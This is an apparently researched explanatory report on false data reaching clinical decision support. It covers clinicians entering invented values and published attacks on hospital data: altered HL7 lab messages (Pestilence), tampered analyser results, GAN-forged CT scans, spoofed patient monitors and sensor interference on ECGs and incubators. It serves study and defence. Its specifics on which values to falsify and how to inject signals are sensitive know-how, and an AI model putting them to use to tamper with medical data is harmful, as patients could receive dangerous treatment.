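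The direction of the errors is another clue, but it doesn't settle whether doctors entered false results on purpose. If they were merely careless, some of their mistakes should have triggered unwarranted alerts, yet Gupta and Raja report that the errors outside the 55 had no effect on the doctors' work. Careless doctors could still produce this pattern. A doctor who accidentally enters a normal result gets an unexpected alert, checks the entry and corrects it, but nothing prompts a doctor who accidentally enters an elevated result to check.

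Gupta told Ridley that the team was surprised by how few errors there were and how few of them could be gaming. The researchers suggested that 90 to 95% may be about as accurate as typed entries get. If so, the 4.2% is a low upper limit on deliberate falsification.

The ceiling is less reassuring than it looks, because for most of the 1,296 patients the doctor may have had no reason to lie. A false result helps the doctor only when the patient is low-risk and has a normal D-dimer. If 300 of the patients met both conditions, for instance, the 55 wrong entries would be 18% of the cases in which a lie was useful.

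The study also checked only the D-dimer, and there are easier ways to get past the form. The standard Wells score gives three points if the doctor thinks a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis, and a score above four usually counts as "likely". If the patient has a heart rate over 100, worth 1.5 points, the doctor can get the scan by overstating a suspicion, which no laboratory record would contradict.

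### Made-up entries on the wards

Interviews give better evidence of intent, though not of how often staff make false entries. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, interviewed 17 staff at a Dutch hospital and observed six people using the record system. One physician said that the same medication pop-up had appeared four weeks earlier, and that prescribing was impossible without entering new data. "You are just going to make it up," the physician said. A nurse described emptying a catheter bag at 11 pm but recording the time as 9.59 pm, because the system closed the day at 10 pm. Only these two interviewees described entering false data, and the researchers did not see it happen. Staff more commonly closed pop-ups without reading them.

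False observations can have more serious effects when they feed an early warning score, which hospitals use to notice patients who are getting worse. In NEWS2, the version most British hospitals use, each abnormal vital sign adds points, and a total of five calls for an urgent review. A patient breathing 26 times a minute gets three points, and another two for being on oxygen. If someone records the rate as 20 without counting, the total falls from five to two, below the threshold for that review.

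Flenady, Dwyer and Applegarth collected accounts from 79 emergency nurses in Australia and concluded that the nurses were more likely than not to record a breathing rate without counting breaths. The hospital required a value for every patient, and a missing value would make the patient's total score wrong. Counting takes up to a minute, during which the nurse appears to be doing nothing in a crowded department. Many nurses thought counting was pointless for a patient with, say, a sore toe, and wrote down a normal rate.

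In *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use* (Nadaf, Bench and colleagues, 2024), 16 nurses in London reported that co-workers frequently falsified breathing rates. One described patients who were visibly catching their breath but had a recorded rate of 20. The nurses disliked the practice but did little about it. Many of their complaints concerned healthcare assistants, whom the researchers did not interview.

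The best source for a rate of false entries is *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (Jackson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of 4,375,654 sets of observations from four Oxford hospitals between 2016 and 2019. Exactly 36.0 °C made up 15.0% of the temperatures, when the overall distribution implied about 4%. The researchers estimated that staff had entered 36.0 in place of the true value in 11.3% of all temperature readings.

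Rounding is a poor explanation, because it affected only about 2% of blood pressures and heart rates. Those readings came from a machine on the same stand as the tablet that staff typed into, while the thermometer was separate and may have been missing or broken. Staff were also far more likely to record 36.0 after a normal temperature (16.0%) than after an abnormal one (5.7%). Some of that gap is real, since a fever takes time to fall, but staff may also have assumed that a patient who seemed well still had a normal temperature.

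Staff seem to have entered 36.0°C more for convenience than to avoid an alert. NEWS2 gives a point for 36.0 and none for 36.1 to 38.0, so someone trying to keep the score down would more likely have entered 36.5. A false 36.0 can still hide a fever. Jackson and colleagues could not establish why staff entered 36.0 or whether patients came to harm.

Their method is less informative about breathing rates. They estimated that staff got 22.5% of the rates by counting breaths for half a minute and doubling the result, which always gives an even number. This is a shortcut but still a measurement. An invented rate of 16 or 18 is also even, so the method cannot distinguish invented rates from doubled counts.

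### When too many orders are urgent

Staff can also raise a score or label to get a faster or stronger response. For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at a hospital in Zhejiang, China. One said nurses overstated patients' risk scores so that doctors would order restraints. The nurses meant to keep patients safe, but a false score could lead to unnecessary restraint. Another described overstating patients' risk of pressure ulcers because the hospital could charge a fee only for high-risk patients.

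Doctors can be similarly tempted to label a scan or blood test "urgent" when it isn't, because they choose the label and also want the result. A false label makes other patients wait longer. Suppose 20 people are waiting for a scanner that takes 15 minutes per scan, and four of them are true emergencies. Staff scan everyone labelled urgent first, in random order, and then the rest. The table gives the average wait in minutes before a scan starts.

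| Patients | Honest labels | Eight false "urgent" labels | Everyone "urgent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four true emergencies | 22.5 | 82.5 | 142.5 |
| Eight whose doctors inflate first | 172.5 | 82.5 | 142.5 |
| Eight others | 172.5 | 232.5 | 142.5 |
| All 20 | 142.5 | 142.5 | 142.5 |

False labels don't make the scanner any faster, so the average wait for all 20 patients stays the same. The eight patients whose doctors inflate their labels first are each scanned an hour and a half sooner, while the emergencies and the last eight patients wait an hour longer. This gives the last eight patients' doctors a reason to inflate too. Once every doctor does, the label no longer affects the order of scans, and a true emergency waits two hours longer than under honest labels.

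Emergency triage, in which a nurse sorts arriving patients by urgency, is partly protected from false labels because the nurse usually gains nothing by moving one patient ahead of another. A patient may still exaggerate symptoms to be seen sooner. Nurses may also choose the higher category when in doubt, because underrating a very sick person is the worse mistake. This caution is not falsification, but too much of it lengthens the urgent queue just as false labels do.

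### Bad behaviour or bad alerts

According to Boonstra and colleagues, some researchers class such workarounds with deliberate errors and sabotage because they bypass checks that protect patients. Others treat them as signs that the software fits the work badly, and as a guide to what needs fixing.

The main argument for the stricter view is that a false entry stays in the record after the busy moment has passed. One nurse in Zhejiang told Wang and colleagues that staff sometimes filled in an hour of a critical-care chart from other hours when the patient seemed fine. A colleague who later tries to establish when the patient began to deteriorate will rely on data that nobody collected for that hour.

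Clinicians can also be wrong about which checks are pointless. For *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management*, Hope, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 ward staff at a hospital in southern England. Many thought the scheduled observations were too frequent, but they also recalled cases in which one had caught a patient's unexpected decline.

The same interviews contain some of the best evidence for blaming the design. A patient with chronic lung disease could score seven on an ordinary day and so need hourly observations, including at night. At first, staff agreed with colleagues to skip some of these and wrote this in the notes. Then the hospital began ranking wards on whether they took observations on time, with no way to record a good reason for missing one. Some staff responded by choosing a setting on the device that stopped the overdue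 warning, which hid the kind of omission that staff had previously written down.

The design view is therefore more useful for getting accurate data, even though the stricter view is right about the danger. Hope and colleagues recommend letting nurses log legitimate reasons for missing observations. A Danish alternative to NEWS also lets nurses adjust the score itself. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* describes a nurse who raised a patient's score as a simple way to tell colleagues about a concern. Nurses can also adjust a score wrongly, but colleagues can see and question the adjustment, which they cannot do with an invented breathing rate.

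Better design can also change what doctors order. *Deployment of a human centred clinical decision support system for pulmonary embolism* (2024) tested a lung-clot tool designed around its users. While the tool was in use, 61.9% of patients had a CT scan, compared with 75.4% without it. These figures don't show whether doctors also answered the tool's questions more honestly.

### Fetching the value instead of asking for it

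Gupta and Raja suggest fixing the D-dimer problem by taking the result straight from the laboratory's system. This would have prevented all 15 false "elevated" entries, because the normal results were already in that system. It would also have shown the doctor any test that a colleague had ordered, and reduced manual data entry.

The technology works fairly well. *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools* describes software built on FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health data over web interfaces. The tool for lung-clot scans gave no alerts in the 30 test cases that needed none, and missed two of the 20 that needed one.

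Fetching data can fail when someone changes the systems that supply it. If the laboratory changes the code for its D-dimer test, software looking for the old code will find nothing, though a doctor reading the report would hardly notice the change. In a survey of hospital informatics chiefs covered by Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, 18 respondents (62%) blamed changes to codes or data fields for malfunctions in their decision support. Only 7% had never had a malfunction. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* adds that such faults often go undetected.

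On the wards, fetching a value requires a sensor that measures it reliably. *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring* followed 48 patients with Covid-19. The sensors captured 98% of the expected temperature data, which would help with Oxford's suspicious 36.0 readings. They captured only 84% of the expected data for heart and breathing rates and 36% for blood pressure. About 60% of the heart rates were within five beats per minute of the nurse's figure. The sensors' breathing rates are harder to judge this way because the nurses' figures may be estimates.

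Automatic capture can even lose information. Churpek (2018), in *Accuracy of Manual versus Automated Respiratory Rates*, raises the possibility that a manually recorded rate also reflects the clinician's impression of the patient. A nurse might record 24 instead of 20 for someone who looks unwell. Churpek suggests that risk scores could include clinicians' subjective assessments, so that a worried nurse could record that concern directly.

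No system can retrieve a doctor's unrecorded judgement, such as whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis or a scan is urgent. For the false entries that remain, the Brigham researchers proposed checking a sample afterwards and, where appropriate, discussing the evidence with the doctors concerned. A radiology department could also check its urgent orders by comparing how often each doctor uses the label and reading a few patients' notes to see whether it was justified.

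## Altered messages and images between hospital systems

If a D-dimer result comes directly from the laboratory's system, the doctor doesn't have to type it in, but it still crosses a network. Someone who can alter it in transit doesn't need a login to the patient's record or help from staff. Researchers have demonstrated this with blood results, an allergy entry and CT scans. They used test equipment, archived scans and a dummy, so their results show that such changes are technically possible but provide little evidence of how often they happen.

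### What a message carries

Hospital systems have exchanged data using HL7 version 2 since the late 1980s. A message is ordinary text divided into fields, and different events produce different kinds of message. *HL7 Data Interfaces in Medical Environments* (Haselhorst, 2017) lists the main kinds as admissions and transfers, orders, and results. A result message usually gives the patient's name and number, the test, the value, its unit, the normal range and a flag for values that are too high or too low. An order also has a priority label, and a transfer message gives the patient's new location.

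Most messages go first to the integration engine, also called an interface engine. It may replace the laboratory's code for a potassium test with the one the patient record uses, and send a copy of the message to the pharmacy. Because the engine routinely makes legitimate changes, a difference between what the laboratory sent and what the record received is not by itself a sign of tampering. Anyone who controls the engine can falsify data for many systems at once.

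Suppose a heart patient has a potassium level of 6.4 millimoles per litre, high enough to disturb the heartbeat. A doctor is about to order spironolactone, which can raise potassium further. The hospital's CDS rule warns against the drug if the latest potassium result is above 5.5. The table shows what would happen if someone changed a single field.

| Changed field | True entry | False entry | Effect |
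| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 6.4 | 4.4 | The rule gives no warning, and the order goes through |
| Abnormal flag | High | Normal | The rule still warns, but an inbox sorted by flag puts the result lower down |
| Patient | Patient A | Patient B | The rule uses A's previous, normal result, and warns against a drug that B may need |
| Location | Heart ward | Surgical ward | The urgent call about the result goes to the wrong nurses |
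| Priority of a repeat test | Urgent | Routine | The laboratory measures the second sample later |

If someone changed only the potassium value, a normal result of 4.4 would contradict the "high" flag still in the message. Changing the flag as well would remove the contradiction. Swapping the patient is harder to notice, because the number, unit and flag are all genuine and agree with one another.

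### Why the receiver accepts a false message

In a standard set-up, the receiving system accepts messages from any computer that can reach it. Haselhorst changed a severe penicillin allergy to "no known allergies" in a test message and sent it from a computer that had never contacted the receiver. The receiver processed the message and returned the usual acknowledgement. An acknowledgement typically confirms only that a message arrived, so a laboratory would get the same one if an intruder had changed a potassium value on the way.

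Version 2.9 of the HL7 standard specifies no encryption method and offers no general way to authenticate the source of data or prevent changes to them. HL7, the organisation that maintains the standard, assumes in the text that "both source and destination applications provide for these requirements". Haselhorst also quotes the organisation's view that encryption belongs in the network connection, not in the message.

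That is a reasonable division of labour, and the web also leaves encryption to the connection rather than the page. However, browsers warn people about unencrypted pages, which pushes website owners to fix them. A hospital interface delivers results equally well without encryption, so its users have no reason to complain.

Some older standards include a checksum, a number computed from the message that reveals accidental transmission errors. It does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match.

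### Pestilence

Two doctors, Christian Dameff and Jeffrey Tully, and a computer science student, Maxwell Bland, demonstrated Pestilence, their attack on HL7 messages, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018. According to UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018), the team built a test network from laboratory devices, computers and servers, and ran blood and urine tests on it. A computer placed between the laboratory's system and the medical record automatically changed the results in transit.

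Researchers altered one set of normal blood results to look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that doctors treat with an insulin drip. They altered another to look like extremely low potassium, which doctors treat with intravenous potassium. UC San Diego warns that either treatment could kill a healthy person.

The weaknesses were already public. The team added clinical knowledge that outsiders usually lack, in this case which numbers would lead a doctor to order a dangerous treatment.

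The team did not enter a real hospital's network, and the demonstration did not measure whether clinicians would believe the results. A doctor who sees ketoacidosis values for a patient who feels well may repeat the test before starting insulin. But if the second result travels over the same connection, it can be falsified too. A reading taken directly from the screen of a ward analyser would be better evidence.

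Pestilence also did not show how many hospitals were open to such an attack. In the summary of their talk *Pestilential Protocol*, Bland, Dameff and r3plicant (Tully's hacker name) (2018) say that hospitals frequently send HL7 messages as plain text over undivided networks with no authentication, but they give no count.

### False results from the analyser itself

Pestilence changed results after they had left the laboratory's system. In 2023, security researchers reported attacks one step earlier, on two standards called POCT1-A and LIS02-A. These connect analysers in laboratories and on wards to the laboratory's information system. The researchers bought a used Siemens blood analyser and a used Philips patient monitor, connected them to computers in a laboratory of their own, and carried out four attacks:

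- They posed as the laboratory's server, and the analyser sent them its test results.
- They changed an HbA1c result, a measure of average blood sugar, from 66 to 41 millimoles per mole on its way to the laboratory's system.
- They posed as the monitor and ended its connection to a central computer, which then received no more readings.
- They altered the monitor's pulse readings on the way to the same computer, so that a patient could appear to have no heartbeat.

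The second attack matters most for decision support. An HbA1c of 48 or more usually indicates diabetes and one below 42 is normal, so the change would move a patient across the threshold of a diabetes rule. It would also be harder to trace than Pestilence, after which an auditor could compare the patient record with the true number in the laboratory's system. In this attack the laboratory's system stores the false number, so fetching the result from there, the remedy for mistyped D-dimers, would return the false number. The true number may remain only in the analyser's memory; the used Siemens device still contained results that seem to have come from its previous owner's patients.

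The set-up favoured the attacker because the researchers assumed the attacker was already inside the network. They also wrote the laboratory server themselves, because they found no suitable free one. The two monitor attacks are weaker evidence about hospitals because they used a Philips protocol meant for collecting research data, and the manufacturer's documentation rules it out for real-time alarms.

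### What FHIR improves, and what it leaves open

Because FHIR runs over web interfaces, a hospital that adopts it can use the encryption and login methods that protect websites. It can also use a standard called SMART on FHIR to control which applications may access which data. With HL7 version 2, hospitals have to build nearly all the protection around the messages.

FHIR does not require encryption, logins or limits on what each user can change, so each installation has to set these up. A FHIR connection also protects data only after they enter it. If a laboratory still sends results by HL7 version 2 and the hospital then converts them to FHIR, a potassium value altered before the conversion will still be wrong when it arrives over the secure connection.

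*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* provides the best recent evidence on both standards, based on an internet scan in October 2025. The scan also covered systems using DICOM, the standard for storing and sending medical images. An endpoint here is one address at which a system answers.

| | HL7 version 2 | FHIR | DICOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endpoints found | 917 | 1,477 | 9,141 |
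| Share with encryption | 0.2% | About a third | Under 5% |
| Endpoints that appeared to give patient data without a login | 30 | 242 | 1,780 |

Most version 2 endpoints receive data and cannot answer queries about patients, which is the only reason version 2 looks fairly safe in the last row. Endpoints that receive data are a greater risk to decision support. None of the 917 version 2 endpoints used a genuine authentication method, and just 14 seemed to check the names of the sending or receiving systems. The researchers therefore assume that an outsider could falsify data on almost all of them, but they did not test this because a false message might have reached a real patient's record.

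The 242 open FHIR endpoints listed about 2.1 million patients in total, though some entries may be duplicates or test data. The researchers asked each server only for the number of patients. Their results show that the servers failed to control read access, but not whether a stranger could also have changed the records.

It is also unclear how many of the systems belonged to working hospitals. The researchers sent warnings covering 5,806 hosts, and only 26 people answered their questionnaire. Thirteen of those said the system was a honeypot, a decoy that security teams set up to watch attackers. The share of honeypots among all the systems is probably lower than half, because people who run decoys may be unusually willing to answer such emails. The scan will have missed some real systems, though, because the team ran it from one place in Germany and checked a limited list of ports.

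The researchers ran their own decoy for nine months. It received 3,425 DICOM requests but no HL7 or FHIR requests, which suggests that nobody was searching the whole internet for hospital message interfaces at the time. This is mildly reassuring about outsiders, but it is not evidence about an intruder who has already chosen a hospital. The warnings also had little effect, as the number of exposed HL7 hosts had fallen by less than 4% four weeks later.

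Most version 2 interfaces sit inside hospital networks, where an internet scan cannot detect them. If those connections are encrypted and a security certificate expires unnoticed, two systems may stop communicating, and a ward may stop receiving results. The researchers who ran the scan accept that this risk may outweigh the benefit of encryption for purely internal traffic. Their argument depends on the internal network keeping intruders out, and a test at one hospital showed how easily that can fail.

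### Adding and removing tumours

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), the best-known experiment on falsified medical images, included a test in a hospital. With the hospital's permission, the team entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to attach a small device to the CT scanner's network connection. They then scanned a dummy. The scanner sent the images across the network twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but left the contents readable. The supplier of the hospital's image archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

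The rest of the study tested whether anyone would notice a false image. The team used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces fake images and the other learns to recognise them. Their program cut a small cube from a lung scan, blanked its centre and filled the gap with invented tissue that fitted the surroundings. They trained one version to add large nodules, the round growths that can be lung cancer, and another to replace them with nearly healthy tissue.

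Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some were false. A screening program that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 also diagnosed the scans. The table shows wrong diagnoses, counted per patient.

| Scans | Three radiologists together | Screening program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 wrong | 30 of 30 wrong |
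| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 wrong | 26 of 30 wrong |
| 10 untouched, healthy | 0 of 30 wrong | 0 of 10 wrong |
| 10 untouched, with cancer | 1 of 30 wrong | 0 of 10 wrong |

Mirsky and colleagues give higher success rates for removal, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, which are closer to the share of individual nodules that the readers missed. They also write that the program misdiagnosed every altered patient, but according to their detailed results it found cancer in four of the 30 removal scans. These differences hardly affect the conclusion that readers who were nearly perfect on genuine scans were almost always wrong on altered ones.

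The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. They still took 60% or 70% of the added cancers for real (the paper gives both figures). Removed cancers were harder to detect. In 30 judgements of places where a cancer had been removed, the radiologists recognised two removals, and they wrongly suspected five of 23 untouched places. The exact rates are uncertain with so few scans, but warning the radiologists clearly did not solve the problem.

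Cruder forgery was much less effective. When the team automatically pasted real nodules into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake because the edges and image noise did not match. The same radiologist also called three of ten genuine cancers fake, so suspicion of tampering can also cause errors.

Adding a tumour to a scan and removing one cause different harms. The radiologists thought a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and all of them for some follow-up. The follow-up would frighten and perhaps injure the patient, but each further test could reveal that the tumour doesn't exist. A patient whose tumour has been removed from the scan goes home, and nobody has a reason to look again until symptoms appear.

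### Image servers on the open internet

An attacker may be able to reach medical imaging servers from outside the hospital. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves counted 3,627 DICOM servers reachable from the internet in November and December 2025. Only five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM, and 99.56% accepted a connection addressed to a default name. Huq and Alves work for TrendAI, which sells protection for such servers, and they relied on a search engine's listings without contacting the servers.

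The October 2025 scan suggests that servers are somewhat stricter than this. It found more than 3,300 cases in which an image server refused a caller that did not give the server's correct name. But such a name is a poor password, because it has at most 16 characters and software manuals often print the default.

DICOM has supported encryption for decades and allows digital signatures within the image file. Mirsky and colleagues thought the best way to detect their attack was to sign each scan at the scanner, but they had never seen a hospital archive use digital signatures.

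### Can software find the false scans?

Falsifying a scan has become easier in the seven years since CT-GAN. Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own networks on hundreds of lung scans. *MedForge* (Chen, He et al., 2026) reports that image editors controlled by written instructions can now add or remove lesions in real scans, and it introduces a test set of such edits covering 19 kinds of disease.

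People still detect false images poorly. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists recognised 45.0% of AI-generated chest X-rays and wrongly suspected 7.6% of real ones. The generated images were entirely synthetic, and recognising them is a different task from finding one altered spot in a real scan. The radiologists did worse when the generator had started from a real, normal X-ray, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

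Detection software works better when it has been trained on similar forgeries. The detector in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) outperformed human experts on synthetic images, in tests that covered six types of medical imaging and twelve generators. For *M3Dsynth*, Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) used three generators to make 8,577 altered lung CT scans. A detector trained on ordinary fake pictures was right about half the time on these scans, no better than chance. After retraining on scans from one of the generators, it was right more than 90% of the time on all three, though the researchers had given it the location to check.

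They also tested six detectors that had to search the whole scan, each set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unaltered scans. The best, TruFor, caught between 89% and 100% of altered scans, depending on which generator it was trained on and which was used to alter the scans. Xception caught 97% of the scans altered by the generator it was trained on, but only 38% of those altered by one of the others.

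That spread explains why researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Zingarini and colleagues conclude that detectors can generalise well, while Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, cite the dataset as evidence that existing detectors are brittle. Their detector learns from scans labelled only "altered" or "untouched", with the altered spot unmarked. On forgeries from generators not used in its training, it beat the alternatives by 9.1 points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It also marks the region that led to its verdict, so a radiologist can examine it. Results on unfamiliar generators are still improving, and they matter most because a real attacker would probably use a generator that the hospital's detector was not trained on.

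Tumours erased from scans remain especially hard to detect. Pontorno and colleagues describe an earlier method that detected added tumours well but erased ones poorly, because the fake tissue that replaces them closely resembles healthy lung.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would give a hospital that performs 40,000 CT scans a year about 400 false alarms to investigate. In most years, probably none of the hospital's alarms would come from an altered scan. Staff could settle each alarm by comparing the archived scan with the original, provided the scanner still had a copy that the attacker could not reach.

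## False readings from monitors and sensors

A hospital that doubts a CT scan can compare it with the original on the scanner. But a bedside monitor replaces its readings every few seconds, so there may be no true value left to compare with. Staff can still examine the patient and can often check a second screen, though whether that screen helps depends on where the attacker changed the reading.

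| Where the reading becomes false | What the attacker needs | Bedside screen | Central station, patient record and CDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the sensor | A transmitter or light source, usually close to the patient, and knowledge of how that model reacts | False | False, and in agreement with the bedside screen |
| Inside the monitor | A way to run their own software on it | Whatever the attacker chooses | Whatever the attacker chooses |
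| On the network | Access to the monitor's network and knowledge of how its messages work | True | False |

A nurse can detect a network attack by comparing the bedside screen with the central station, because the two show different numbers. After interference at the sensor, both screens show the same wrong number. The nurse can then detect the error only by checking the patient's condition or a separate instrument, and a CDS system usually has access to neither.

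### A true bedside screen and a false central station

A central station lets one nurse or technician watch many patients at once. In 2018 the security company McAfee tested whether someone on the network could change what it shows. The company's *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds* describes how the team bought a patient monitor and a compatible central station on eBay. Both dated from about 2004, and the central station ran a version of Windows XP, but several local hospitals confirmed that these models were still in use. The team used a heartbeat simulator costing less than $100 in place of a patient. The monitor and central station exchanged readings without encryption.

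The team first replaced the monitor with a small computer that replayed a recorded heartbeat of 80 beats per minute. The central station accepted it as the patient's monitor. Swapping the devices briefly interrupts the connection, but Shaun Nordeck, a doctor who advised the team, thought staff would probably not notice, because leads often come loose when patients move or change clothes. The swap also removes the alarm in the patient's room.

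In the second test, the monitor stayed connected and the team altered its readings on the way to the central station. The central station showed 180 beats per minute while the bedside screen still showed the true rate. If an early warning score took its data from the same connection, the false reading would have a large effect on the score. NEWS2, for example, gives three points for a pulse of 180 and none for 80.

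Nordeck expected a nurse or technician who saw an abnormal rhythm to page a doctor, who would typically ask for a printout from the central station. That printout would show the false rhythm. The doctor might also order a separate ECG, but a normal result would not rule out the abnormal rhythm, since a short recording often misses a rhythm that comes and goes. The patient's blood pressure would be normal too, but the treatment guideline that McAfee consulted still leads to medication for a stable patient with such a rhythm. Nordeck listed a longer hospital stay, extra tests and drug side effects as the likely harms.

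Hiding a real emergency this way would be harder, because the bedside monitor would still measure the true heart rate and sound its own alarm. An attacker could avoid that problem by replacing the monitor, but a nurse on a routine check could find the patient disconnected.

McAfee's attack works only if the attacker is already on the same network as the devices, knows how they communicate and chooses values that clinicians will believe. The team tested one pair of old devices outside a hospital. Even so, the test is better evidence about what nurses would see than the 2023 attack on a Philips monitor, because McAfee altered the connection that supplies the central station, while the Philips attack used a protocol meant for research data. McAfee reported the problem to the manufacturer and recommended encryption, authentication and a separate network for medical equipment.

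### Control of the monitor itself

An attacker who controls a monitor's software can also falsify what the bedside screen shows. On 30 January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about the CMS8000, a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec. Epsimed sold the same device under the name MN-120.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) lists three problems. An unauthorised user could control the monitor remotely. Its software contained a backdoor, a hidden function that can let someone bypass security controls. The monitor also sent patient data outside the hospital or home once it was connected to the internet. The FDA added that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. A nurse who borrowed the monitor from the next bed to check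 a suspicious reading might get another false one.

CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* based that description on a fixed internet address in the software, from which the monitor could fetch and install files. Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty, bought one of the monitors, took it apart and reached a different conclusion. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* calls it most likely an insecure design, for two main reasons:

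- Contec's manuals print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central station. Contec's error was to choose an address on the public internet instead of one reserved for internal networks, so a monitor on a differently configured network may try to contact an outside computer.
- Team82 could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was starting up, which would require someone to be beside it.

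The printed address is good evidence against a secret plan, since a manufacturer would hardly publish the location of its own backdoor. The button is weaker evidence that the risk is low, because it protects only the update function. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* lists a separate flaw that an attacker could use over the network without any action by staff. Team82 itself used the insecure update in 2022 to take over a monitor and fake a patient's vital signs in a demonstration. The dispute is therefore mainly about Contec's intentions. Those affect the likelihood that someone was already planning to use the flaw, but an unrelated attacker could exploit a careless design just as well as a deliberate backdoor.

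CISA updated its advisory on 25 February 2025 to add a flaw that Team82 had reported, but continued to classify the update function as hidden. CISA knew of no public exploitation of any of these flaws. The FDA said it knew of no related cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths, though staff could mistake an attack for an ordinary fault.

The FDA advised clinicians to check whether the displayed vital signs match the patient's physical state. This check should catch a monitor that shows no heartbeat for a patient who is talking. It is much less useful if the screen shows an oxygen level of 95% and the true level is 89%, because a clinician can't reliably see that difference by looking at the patient.

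Contec later produced a software patch, which the FDA announced on 2 July 2025. The patch removes the monitor's networking, so only someone in the room can read the vital signs. This blocks remote attacks but also stops the monitor from sending readings to a central station or a CDS system. If staff type the readings in instead, the CDS system may again receive invented and copied values like those found in ward records.

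Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has subpoenaed Contec and Epsimed, according to The Capitolist's *James Uthmeier Subpoenas Chinese Medical Device Firm Over Security Concerns*. His office alleges that the companies left out important facts about the monitor's security, and that Epsimed presented itself as a manufacturer when it was relabelling Contec's product. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not establish that either company broke the law.

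### Interference at the sensor

Even a secure monitor on an encrypted network can receive a false signal from its own sensor. An ECG machine measures voltages of about one millivolt on the skin, and its wires can act as aerials and pick up interference. Digital circuits work with voltages of a volt or more, so they can tolerate interference that would obscure the heart's signal.

Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *Ghost Talk*, describe the attack with a simple sum. If s(t) is the true signal at time t and m(t) is the one the attacker adds, the machine measures

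s'(t) = s(t) + m(t)

When m is much larger than s, the measured signal is nearly all m. In the earlier notation, where a reading is x = h(S, ε), the attacker has added m to the noise ε and left the patient's state S unchanged.

The team connected an ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment, and then transmitted an imitation heartbeat. After one or two minutes the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. The false beats were visible on one lead of the printout, so a doctor who read the other leads might still have recognised the fibrillation, but a CDS system that received only the pulse rate could not have detected it.

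The attack was easier in this set-up because two of the leads hung loose within 5 centimetres of the transmitting antenna. Foo Kune and colleagues also tested implanted heart devices. With a transmitter of about 10 watts, they could block a pacemaker's pulses or trigger a defibrillator's shocks from one to two metres away when the device and its leads were in open air. In salt water, which better imitates the body, the range fell to less than 5 centimetres. Tech Briefs' *Improving the Security of Sensors in Implantable Medical Devices* reports that the researchers knew of no real attack and considered one extremely difficult.

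An experiment on an infant incubator worked at more practical distances. Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, interfered with the amplifier that strengthens the temperature sensor's faint signal. When such an amplifier picks up a rapidly alternating voltage, its output can shift by a steady amount. For one common type of transistor, the shift in current is

ΔI = (V / V_T)² × I / 4

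Here V is the size of the interfering voltage, I is the transistor's normal current and V_T is a constant of about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Filters after the amplifier remove rapid fluctuations, but a steady shift passes through and looks like a real change in temperature.

Tu and colleagues used a 4-watt transmitter to make the incubator heat its cabin to 38.5 °C from 1.9 metres away and cool it to 29 °C from one metre. Neither test set off the temperature alarms. The team measured these distances in open air and assumed that the attacker could watch the incubator's readings or indicator lights while adjusting the signal.

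The incubator's control loop can turn a false reading into a real change in temperature without setting off an alarm. Suppose a nurse sets the cabin to 35 °C, and interference lowers every reading by 3.5 degrees. The controller receives a reading of 31.5 and heats the cabin until the reading returns to 35, which leaves the cabin at 38.5. In general, if the interference adds b to the true value and the controller brings the reading to its target T, the true value settles at T − b. Because the reading then matches the target, an alarm that relies on the same sensor would not sound, but a separate thermometer would show the problem.

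An alarm does not guarantee safety either. Tu and colleagues mention an accidental malfunction in which an incubator overheated and a baby died. The alarm sounded, but the nurses did not hear it in the noisy unit.

Light can interfere with optical sensors in a similar way. Some cameras estimate a person's pulse from small changes in the light the face reflects, a contactless form of the PPG used in wearables. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021), Speth, Vance and colleagues falsified these measurements with LEDs close to the face, in a way that people could hardly see. They could also produce a strong pulse signal on a 3D-printed mask. *Light Commands* (2020), a study of laser attacks on voice assistants, cites an experiment by Park and colleagues in which light falsified the readings of the sensor that counts drops in an infusion pump. *A Survey on Security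 and Privacy Issues in Modern Healthcare Systems* (2020) identifies the target as an infrared sensor. A pump that uses the drop count to control its flow could then deliver too much or too little of a drug.

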